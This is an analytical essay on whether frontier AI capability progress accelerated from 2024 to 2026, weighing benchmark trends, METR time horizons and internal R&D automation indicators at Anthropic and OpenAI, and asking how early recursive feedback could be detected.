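The first and last rows give doubling times converted from annual growth rates of 3-fold and 10-fold in *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 update. The two middle rows come from METR (2026) and cover the same years. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Changing the tasks alone therefore shortened the doubling time by a fifth.

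That makes the next change of tasks important. By February 2026 the best models were already close to the 16-hour limit of the old task set. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the main result is that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The new tasks raise the limit on what can be measured, but they could also change the slope of the trend again.

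### What happened in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the shape of the trend on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and used each to predict the next six months of scores. It then added another observation and repeated the test. This method penalises curves that fit past data but predict badly.

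On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did about as well on individual measures, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of trend. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

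This account could still be right even though the break that others found in April 2024 came five months before the first reasoning model. Their methods fit two lines that have to meet, so they can't represent a sudden jump and can make one look like a bend several months earlier. On Epoch AI's newer lines, reasoning models started 4.7 points above the others in September 2024 and then pulled away by 7.8 points a year. If we extend both lines backwards, they meet 4.7 / 7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024.

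**A one-time gain from reasoning models** could mean a single jump in capability or a temporary period of faster growth. The gain wasn't only a jump, because progress would then have returned to about 6 points a year, and it hasn't. The faster growth could still be temporary if it came from the one-off shift of compute into reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the compute. The ECI had not slowed by September 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

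More spending is a weaker explanation. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, a rise from 8 to 15 points a year requires the annual growth factor of effective compute to be 10^(7/15), or about 2.9, times as large as before. If training compute alone accounted for the change, a developer whose training compute had grown 5-fold a year would have needed almost 15-fold growth. Epoch AI's record shows roughly 5-fold growth a year since 2020, with no jump of that size. Computation at answer time may still have contributed, since it grew over the same months and the record leaves it out.

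The mix of benchmarks could account for part of the change. Lewis found 1.5-fold sharper separation in newer benchmarks. If that applied in full to every score after April 2024, the ECI's 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.25-fold. The subject tested also matters. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's maths version of the index but 164 on the software version, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the current rate. The three measures that sped up concentrate on maths and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest.

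Progress on other work may have been slower. Ramez Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. The acceleration on benchmarks could therefore be real but apply to only part of the work people want AI to do.

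METR scores old and new models on one set of tasks, which seems to answer the objection about the mix, but the scale of its time horizon may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task, which takes people 15 times as long as a 2-minute one, is hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

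The best models passed through the part of the scale where doublings are easier in 2023 and 2024, so some of METR's speed-up in those years may be an artifact of the scale. But the scale can't explain why the horizon kept growing quickly beyond half an hour, where each doubling is harder. Correcting the scale would probably move the acceleration later, closer to the arrival of reasoning models, without removing it.

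Feedback is the explanation that least fits the 2024 change. It should make the growth rate keep rising, but the ECI shows a single change in the rate followed by two years of steady growth. Models in early 2024 could also do little research on their own. Feedback may still have begun since then, but too weakly to show in the index.

These explanations make different predictions. The table projects the ECI from GPT-6 Astra's 166 to the end of 2027. The values are simple extrapolations, and the 30% in the last row is an assumption.

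| Explanation | What should happen next | ECI at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time gain that has run out | Growth returns to about 6 points a year | 174 |
| More compute | Growth continues at about 14 points while compute keeps pace, then slows with it | Up to 185 |
| Changed mix of benchmarks | The bend disappears when all models take the same tests | 185 if the mix stays the same |
| Feedback | The yearly rate itself keeps rising, here by 30% a year | 189 |

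A return to the old rate would be easy to see because it would leave the index about 10 points below the steady trend. Feedback of this strength would raise the index only 4 points above that trend.

### A false start in early 2026?

In spring 2026, many people thought AI progress was starting to accelerate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos followed two months later with striking hacking abilities. Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and judged it too early to tell.

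Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on the ECI, close to the trend line's 159.6 for early April. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. One reader pointed out that both figures came from the same Anthropic scores. The outside estimates compared Mythos with every company's models, while Anthropic's chart compared it only with earlier Claude models. METR's tasks were too short to show whether progress had accelerated, since Todd's extrapolation gave a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and the longest task took 30 hours.

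Todd considered four explanations. The first is that Mythos was a fluke, or that Anthropic caught up after lagging behind. The second is that Anthropic used an unusually large increase in training compute, which would be hard to repeat. The third is that models learned general skills for long tasks, in which case the horizon should keep growing faster. The fourth is that AI is making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He thought the first two most plausible.

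Todd's argument against the last one is mostly arithmetic. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold productivity gain, but he trusted an outside estimate of 1.6 times. He reckoned that, with compute limited, this would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, whereas making six months of progress in two would require a factor of 3.

Epoch AI's public scores support the idea of catching up. Claude 3 Opus set a record in February 2024, but by September 2025 Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind GPT-5. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took the lead again. Anthropic's best score rose 12.9 points a year while the company was falling behind and 22.4 a year while it recovered, which looks like a 1.7-fold acceleration. But over the whole period it rose 15.8 a year, close to the rate of the frontier. If we extend the recovery to Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164 in September, the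 second rate drops to 18.5 a year and the acceleration to 1.4-fold.

Revenue can mislead in a similar way. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and Anthropic's share was increasing. If one company starts with 80% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 20% and grows 10-fold, their total revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up.

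The trend in the best AI score can bend upward for the same reason. If a developer whose scores rise 20 points a year overtakes one whose scores rise 14, the record starts rising faster at that point.

Todd also noted that the price of renting AI chips, which had historically fallen about 30% a year, had risen 30% in four months. More capable models could cause this by making each chip more valuable, but so could a temporary rush of demand for coding tools.

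He listed several things to watch, including whether the next one or two big releases would also score above the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.6 points above the trend line in April 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.5 above it in June, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.7 above it in September. All three were well inside the 90% range, so the acceleration that people felt that spring has not appeared on the public index.

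### Unreleased models and pauses

The public index can only include models that outsiders can test. Its record stayed at 162.5 from June 2026 until GPT-6 Astra appeared in September. By late August the record was 2.5 points below the trend line, and someone who checked then might have reported a slowdown. A week later, the new record was above the line. METR's series also has gaps, because METR may measure a model late or skip it.

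A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it moves the whole trend later without changing its slope, but a growing delay lowers the slope. If a developer improves by 14 points in a year while its delay grows from two months to five, the public sees only nine months of that progress, or 10.5 points. If the developer had also sped up by a third, the public index would rise by 14 points, the same as with no speedup and a constant delay.

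METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used scores for models that Anthropic had not released, a sign that unreleased models now matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on the company's internal index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the change to AI.

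The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for public models alone can also be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including the internal models makes that explanation hard to defend, but has a smaller effect on the estimate itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

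METR's result is the best evidence so far that progress has sped up again since 2024, but it doesn't show a speed-up across the whole frontier. It covers only one company and uses an index that favours tasks with easily checked answers. METR also warns that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and part of the change could be the recovery visible in the public scores.

Pauses in training distort the trend too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down together, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. With the index rising 14 points a year, a two-week pause would leave it about half a point lower than it would otherwise be, and a three-month pause 3.5 points lower. The shorter pause's effect would be too small to distinguish from noise. The longer pause could completely hide an acceleration, because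 it would lower the index regardless of how fast researchers were finding improvements.

Analysts could correct some of this by dating each model by the end of its training instead of its release, and by recording any pauses so that they can compare progress per month of active work. METR had training end dates for three of Anthropic's unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. For most other developers, the public has only release dates.

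### How late a trend reveals acceleration

Even a perfect record would reveal a gradual acceleration late. Suppose the ECI has been rising 15 points a year, and the yearly rate now starts to increase by 30% of that original value each year. After t years the rate is 15 × (1 + 0.3t), and the index has risen by

15t + 2.25t²

The first term is the old trend and the second is the excess. If 4 points of excess are enough to convince us, we would detect the acceleration after √(4 / 2.25) = 1.33 years, or 16 months. By then AI would be improving at 21 points a year.

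That assumes we know the old slope exactly. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put it at 15.5 points a year in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. An error of 2.5 points a year in the slope would accumulate over time, as would any excess over the old trend.

| Months since the acceleration began | Points per year by then | Excess over the old trend | Possible error from the old slope |
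|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 21.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 24.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

For the first year, an error in the slope could account for all the excess. The excess takes 24 months to exceed 4 points plus the possible slope error, or 19 months if the two errors are independent and we combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The 4-point threshold is also fairly low, since in September 2026 the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-setting model was 5.5 points above the trend line.

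A sudden change is much easier to detect. If the rate doubled overnight from 15 to 30 points a year, the excess would reach 4 points in just over three months. Ho and colleagues found a similar delay of two to three months in simulated data, assuming moderate noise and a speed-up that affected every model. Noise mattered more than the size of the change. Going from half their normal noise level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Their false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and how long they observed the trend.

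An abrupt breakthrough, like the arrival of reasoning models, would therefore show up in the index within months, but a feedback loop that strengthened gradually could run for a year and a half or more while the index still seemed to rise in a straight line.

### When feedback starts to amplify itself

Mikhail Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives another reason why feedback may be hard to see. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which tells us whether each infected person infects more than one other. Here, the question is whether a small extra gain in AI capability leads to a larger or smaller gain in the next round of development:

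R = χa / σ

Here, a is how much an extra unit of capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes with each unit of capability. If an extra unit could make research 20% more productive, three-quarters of that benefit reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 10% harder, then R is approximately 0.75 × 0.20 / 0.10 = 1.5. Extra gains grow from round to round when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues derived a closely related threshold from elasticities.

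R doesn't say how quickly this happens. That also depends on the current speed of progress, v, and on the delay, τ, before a better model makes research more productive. When R is close to 1, an extra gain grows at a yearly rate of about

λ ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

The product vσ is the rate at which research gets harder per year. As an illustration, take vσ = 1 a year and a delay of half a year. With R at 1.1, the rate is

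0.1 / (1 + 0.55) = 0.065

and the extra gain takes ln 2 / 0.065, or about 11 years, to double. With R at 1.5 the rate is 0.5 / 1.75 = 0.29, and doubling takes about 2.4 years.

These times depend heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured. Burtsev considers a half-year delay plausible, but the value of 1 for vσ is only a round number. His reference scenario starts at about 0.08 a year, and at that value doubling takes about 87 years if R is 1.1 and 18 years if R is 1.5.

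The formula is more useful for showing how hard it would be to notice R crossing 1. With vσ at 1, an extra gain of one ECI point would grow to about 1.07 points after a year if R were 1.1, and shrink to about 0.93 points if R were 0.9. AI research amplifies itself only in the first case, but the difference between the two is far smaller than the error in the index.

Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplifying feedback. If a developer hires more researchers or buys more chips, v rises and capability grows faster. But research also uses up its easier ideas faster, and in the basic model R stays the same. Even a visible contribution from AI doesn't mean the process has become self-amplifying, because AI can speed up its own development considerably while R remains below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, whose dates are illustrative, R never reaches 1, yet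 feedback shortens the time to AGI from 24 years to about 21, and the time to ASI from 96 years to 74.

Faster research also can't make the amplification arbitrarily fast, because each gain has to wait for the next model. As v grows without limit, λ approaches ln R / τ. With R at 1.5 and a half-year delay, doubling would still take about 10 months. Shortening the development cycle would reduce that time, but adding researchers to the same cycle would not.

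Amplification may also end by itself. In the basic model, σ rises as researchers approach the limits of their current methods, so R eventually falls below 1. A new architecture could extend those limits and start another period of growth. On a capability chart, this might appear as several separate bursts and resemble a series of unrelated inventions.

Burtsev argues that to find out whether R is above 1, researchers have to estimate the gain from AI and the growing difficulty of research over several development cycles. They would also have to look beyond a single company. Suppose each of two developers passes on 0.7 of an extra gain to its own next model and 0.5 to its rival's, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each has an R of 0.7 alone, but if both start with the same extra gain, each receives 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 times that gain in the next round.

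## Measuring earlier signals inside AI developers

Suppose AI began to speed up research noticeably in June 2026. If the benefit takes half a year to reach a finished model, and a gradual acceleration takes another 19 to 24 months to show up in the public trend, outsiders will see it between July and December 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher before then, by March 2028.

Developers can look for signs of feedback much sooner, because they have records of each step by which it works:

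1. AI does research tasks.
2. Researchers produce more as a result.
3. Experiments yield more progress per unit of compute.
4. Algorithmic efficiency grows faster.
5. The next model is better, or arrives sooner.

The first steps are the easiest to measure, but a large change in them may have little effect on the last step. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the process. Four mainly concern whether people can still catch errors and sabotage by AI, and most of the others correspond to a step in this chain. The paper warns that many of the metrics record automation that has already happened, so they give early warning only relative to the public trend.

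### How much of the research AI does

Benchmarks of research skills give the earliest signal, since a model has to be capable of a task before researchers can rely on it. Outsiders can run them too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI receives the materials behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. But real research projects have vaguer goals, take longer, and need people to coordinate them. Chan and colleagues conclude that higher scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. Scores can also rise because the answers have leaked into a model's training data.

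The next signal comes from records of what AI does at work, which these outsiders depend on the companies to provide. Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI and calls the result its R&D Automation Index. The readings below come from Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 90% at this level or above |
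| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26%, up from less than 1% in February |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no person involved | None in any measured area |

"Leads" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a person still sets the task and supervises the work. The ratings also involve judgement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based them on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that AI systems may be judging work that AI produced.

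The index could also rise without AI taking over any existing work. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month and AI leads 10 of them. Small jobs then become so easy that the team adds 20 a month it would previously have skipped, and AI leads all of those. AI's share rises from 10% to 25%, although people still lead 90 tasks a month. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as an artifact of the method. It is good evidence that Anthropic's researchers now hand over whole tasks, but weak evidence about how much faster they make progress.

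OpenAI makes a similar claim in different units. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Total agent time had been below total human time until June.

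As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full day. If a new model finished the same work in half the time, the figure would fall even though the agents had become more useful.

Spending on agents is also very uneven. The median researcher by usage spent more than $600 a day at public prices, and the one at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000, almost 12 times as much. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

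Task outcomes are more informative than running time. According to OpenAI, success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the published rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably favours work that is easy to check. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's post doesn't compare these results with METR's trend, so it doesn't test Ramez Naam's view that the company's models have fallen behind that trend on real research tasks.

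The share of successful tasks that agents complete without help may be the best of these early signals. It should rise before AI can lead longer projects, and it can't rise just because researchers start more agents. But giving agents easier work could raise it, so a developer would have to report it for a fixed mix of tasks.

### Judgement and open-ended research

If AI improves at carrying out tasks but not at choosing them, people will remain the bottleneck. Anthropic has tested how well its models choose, using records of real research sessions. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that the model sees a session up to the point where a researcher took a wrong turn, then proposes the next step. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5.

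That is a real improvement between models on the same test, but it doesn't show that Mythos has better judgement than the researchers. The test uses moments when a researcher went wrong, so the human choices are worse than usual. A fair comparison would pick moments at random, including the many when the researcher chose well.

Other evidence on AI's research ability is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a large study in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. They also cite a 2026 report on four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in the choice of ideas and their execution. In developers' own tests, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation task, but they solved few complex debugging problems.

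OpenAI, by contrast, reports that its agents are very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of its main support channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. The two results may concern different kinds of fault, since a familiar error in a company's own software is easier to recognise than a bug that test designers chose because it was hard.

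### Whether researchers produce more

Code is the easiest output to count. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Lines merged per engineer per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Neither number measures research. AI often writes longer code than a person would, and people may now write programs that weren't worth the effort before. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI-generated work has defects, how serious the defects are and how long they take to find. If output rose eightfold and a quarter of it later needed replacing, the useful increase would be sixfold, before subtracting the time spent finding and fixing the defects. Even a low defect rate wouldn't show that the code had led to a better model.

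Surveys, such as the one behind Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure, cover more of the job but depend on people's judgement of their own work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

Chan and colleagues note that staff may exaggerate an AI tool's benefit in surveys while the tool is new, then understate it once they take the tool for granted. Surveys can also miss tasks that AI has taken over completely, because staff no longer think of them as part of the job.

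Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. Researchers assign tasks at random to people with AI and people without it, then compare the results. A METR trial in 2025 found that AI tools made software engineers less productive. That result concerns models from early 2025, so it doesn't show whether today's models help. It is still a good reason to distrust usage figures, since the engineers in the trial used the tools.

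Chan and colleagues recommend comparing three groups on the same research tasks: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. When AI alone does as well as the mixed group, people no longer improve the results on those tasks. Such trials are expensive, and results from different years are hard to compare because participants' skills differ.

Software that tracks how researchers spend their time would be cheaper. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40% of her week writing code. A year later, she produces the same code by spending 10% of her week writing and 25% reviewing AI's code. AI has cut her writing time by three-quarters but freed only 5% of her week, enough for about 5% more work overall. A company that recorded only writing time would greatly overestimate the benefit.

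The number of researchers is harder to interpret. A developer might need fewer researchers if AI did much of their work, but AI can also make researchers more valuable while some essential task still depends on them. Continued hiring is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't helping.

### What the experiments yield

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the data began in January 2025. OpenAI links this to greater use of its coding agent but adds that its available compute has also grown significantly. The number could also rise if researchers run smaller experiments.

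A better measure of the third step is how much algorithms improve per unit of experimental compute. Only developers can calculate this, because it requires knowing how much compute they use for experiments and how much each change improves their models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so even a modest increase in improvement per unit of compute would matter.

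This measure needs the right baseline because it can fall even when progress is steady. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year while experimental compute grows 3.3-fold. The natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1.10 each year, but each year's gain takes 3.3 times as much compute as the last, so the yield falls to 30% of its previous level every year.

| Yield compared with the previous year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency that year |
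|---|---|
| 30% | 3× |
| 50% | 6.1× |
| 100% | 37× |

A yield that falls by only half would thus be a strong sign of acceleration. Waiting for the yield to rise would mean waiting for algorithms to improve more than 37-fold in a year. The baseline depends on how fast a developer adds compute, so it has to be calculated from actual growth in compute, as it is for the overall trend.

A lucky discovery could raise the yield for a few months, and so could a backlog of old ideas if researchers finally had time to put them into a model. A developer could reduce both problems by averaging over several release cycles and dating each improvement to when its experiments took place.

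Safety restrictions can also make these measurements misleading. In August 2026, OpenAI required researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing capacity for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59%, while capacity for the same kind of work on other models rose 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Anyone who tracked only the most advanced model would have reported a sharp drop in research, even though most of the lost capacity had moved to other models.

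### When faster code becomes faster training

The fourth step is growth in algorithmic efficiency, which Chan and colleagues propose tracking alongside the efficiency of running finished models. AI developers could measure this growth best, because outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the compute used to train models released since 2024.

Even an accurate efficiency figure can mislead if the target is too easy. A developer might become more and more efficient at reaching 50% on a test while its best possible score stayed at 75%. Developers should therefore report efficiency at several levels of performance, including one near the frontier.

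Anthropic runs a narrower test, in which it gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version. BeInCrypto reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

If Anthropic made its training 52 times as efficient, its models would gain about 26 ECI points, at 15 points for each tenfold gain in efficiency. No such jump has happened. A program that a person can make four times faster in a day still has easy speedups left, and engineers have probably already found most of these in the software behind frontier models. There may also be a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip. A kernel that already uses half of the chip's capacity can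 become at most twice as fast.

The test is still a useful early signal because the result is easy to verify and every model starts from the same program. It shows that AI has become much better at one kind of optimisation. To judge its practical effect, we would need Anthropic to report how much AI-written changes speed up the training of its next large model.

### Why large gains shrink along the chain

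Much of the difference between the early and late steps arises because the slowest parts of a process limit the whole, which in computing is called Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code.

The table shows how two hypothetical productivity gains would affect the capability trend. In the first, AI lets researchers write eight times as much code per hour, and coding used to take 30% of their time. In the second, AI makes them four times as productive at everything. Both cases assume that the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is one-third and that the pace of algorithmic progress rises in proportion to research effort. Before either gain, the ECI rises 15 points a year, of which better algorithms contribute 5.2.

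| Step | Faster coding only | Faster at all research work |
|---|---|---|
| Initial gain | 8× | 4× |
| Work per researcher | 1.36× | 4× |
| Research effort, with compute unchanged | 1.11× | 1.59× |
| Points a year from algorithms | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Total ECI points a year | 15.6 | 18.1 |

An eightfold gain in coding speeds up overall progress by less than 4%, too little to detect in public scores. Even if people worked four times as fast at everything, AI would improve only about 20% faster. The extra speed would also fade if researchers gained nothing further from AI, because they would use up the easier ideas sooner.

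The 30% is an assumption, and the gain would be larger if AI also took over reviewing code, planning experiments and reading results. But the calculation shows that code output can rise eightfold while the capability trend barely changes. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it also expects overall progress to be slower than its individual metrics suggest, because the least automatable tasks take up more of researchers' effort and compute remains limited.

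By the same arithmetic, an index of automation can barely change while research accelerates suddenly. If AI goes from doing 95% of the work almost instantly to doing 98%, the index gains only three points, but the maximum speed-up of research rises from 20-fold to 50-fold. Chan and colleagues warn that research could be heavily automated yet held back by one human task, such as setting the overall direction, and then speed up dramatically once AI took over that task too.

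But AI could greatly speed up research before it automates all of it, a possibility that METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking. Anyone watching only for the first AL5 rating could therefore miss the speed-up.

### What developers could publish

Cunningham and colleagues identify three kinds of missing data as the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside AI companies; how research spending divides among staff, data, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers; and how much AI contributes directly to research, for example its share of technical advances.

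Growth in research effort is an average of the growth in each input, weighted by that input's share of spending. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, but how much this added to research effort depends on AI coding's share of research spending. If that share was 5% at the end of the period, it averaged about 1% over the six months. If it was 40% at the end, it averaged about 9%.

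Suppose staff and experimental compute each tripled every year, and total research compute grew 3.3-fold a year. Research effort would then grow about 1.8-fold over the six months in the first case and 2.6-fold in the second. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the estimated return to research would be about 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The same 100-fold increase could therefore leave the estimate almost unchanged or lower it by more than a third.

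Compute's share of all research spending is easier to publish, since companies already keep these accounts, and it should rise as AI replaces labour. But it can also rise because chips become more expensive. A team that spends $30 million on salaries and $60 million on compute has a compute share of 67%. If chip prices double and the team buys the same amount of compute, the share rises to 80% without any more automation. Reporting how the compute is used would help distinguish these explanations. A shift in compute from serving customers to running agents inside the company would be better evidence of automation, though it could also reflect weak customer demand.

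AI's share of technical advances is closer to what we want to know, but a simple count would be misleading. Suppose a new model has ten improvements. AI found eight that each raise efficiency by 2%, and people found one that raises it by 50% and another that raises it by 20%. AI produced 80% of the improvements but, on a logarithmic scale, only 21% of the gain. A developer could measure each improvement's effect by removing it from the finished recipe and retraining a small model. As with the components of the transformer, the separate gains may not multiply, so the developer should also test removing all of AI's contributions together.

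It is also hard to divide credit for an improvement between people and AI. A person may have suggested the idea that an agent tested, or chosen one promising result from a hundred that the agent produced. And if an engineer would have found the same improvement a week later, AI brought progress forward by only a week.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Suppose the answers are 1.3, 1.4 and 2 times as much. Doubling both then yields about 10% more than the 1.82 found by multiplying the separate gains, so each input makes the other more useful. That would be a sign that scarce compute limits what extra AI labour can achieve. The answers would be guesses, but managers make decisions about the same trade-off in their work.

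Companies have reasons to keep much of this private, since a breakdown of compute would reveal their strategy to competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry totals. Companies might also understate automation to avoid regulation or overstate it to impress investors, so outside checks matter. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own staff's.

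### Signs that one route is improving another

Most of these indicators measure how much AI helps with research in general. Showing that progress on one route speeds up another requires evidence that a better model led to a specific improvement in data, software, hardware or architecture, and that this improvement led to a better successor.

**Data** offers the most direct test. A developer could have its current model and the previous one each produce the same amount of training data, then train two identical small models, one on each dataset. If the small model trained on the older model's data needs 1.3 times as much compute to match the other, the newer model's data provides a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3. Repeating the test with each new generation would show whether the gain is growing.

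The students could only be copying the skills of a stronger teacher, as in distillation, which would help a follower catch up without advancing the frontier. Stronger evidence would be a full-size successor that outperforms the teacher but does worse when trained without the teacher's data. The developer would also need to count the compute used to produce that data. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help with data for later stages of training, including the tasks and scoring programs for reinforcement learning, whereas better filtering of web text looks more like a one-time gain.

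**Kernels** should improve sooner, because a computer can quickly check whether a faster version gives the same answers. If a set of kernels takes up 40% of training time and AI makes them twice as fast, training takes 80% as long, a 1.25-fold speedup worth about 1.5 ECI points at the usual rate. Repeated speedups would be evidence of feedback, but the first few may only show that AI has found the easy ones.

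**Architectures** take longer to test because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works and whether it still works at a larger scale, so Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less here. An AI-designed architecture that kept its advantage in a large training run would therefore be a more important signal than a similar gain from kernels. Developers should test it at several scales, since an improvement that works only on small models would be a false alarm, and one that grows with compute could be worth far more than its first result suggests.

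**Chip designs** take the longest to affect AI progress because manufacturers still have to produce the chips. The most useful early comparison would be the performance per dollar of an AI-designed part against that of the best human design on the same manufacturing process. Comparing chip generations would credit AI with manufacturing improvements too.

### The indicators side by side

The lead times below are rough estimates of how much earlier each indicator could reveal a gradual acceleration than the public capability trend would. They start from the 25 to 30 months in the opening example and allow time to collect enough readings. An indicator with a longer lead is more likely to give a false alarm, because more steps lie between it and a better model.

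| Indicator | Link in the chain | Latest reading | Likely lead time | What could cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | AI does research tasks | Reproducing papers: from about 20% to the top of the scale in 15 months | More than 2 years | Leaked answers; tasks with unusually clear goals |
| Share of research that AI leads | AI does research tasks | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026, from under 1% in February | About 2 years | Generous AI judges; extra small tasks |
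| Tasks that AI completes without help | AI does research tasks | Under half of successful 4–8 hour tasks at OpenAI | About 2 years | Researchers choose easier tasks |
| Code merged per engineer | Researchers produce more | About 8× at Anthropic since 2024 | About 2 years | Longer code; delays in review |
| Research productivity | Researchers produce more | 4× in Anthropic's staff survey; 1.4–2× in METR's | About 2 years | People overestimate their own gains |
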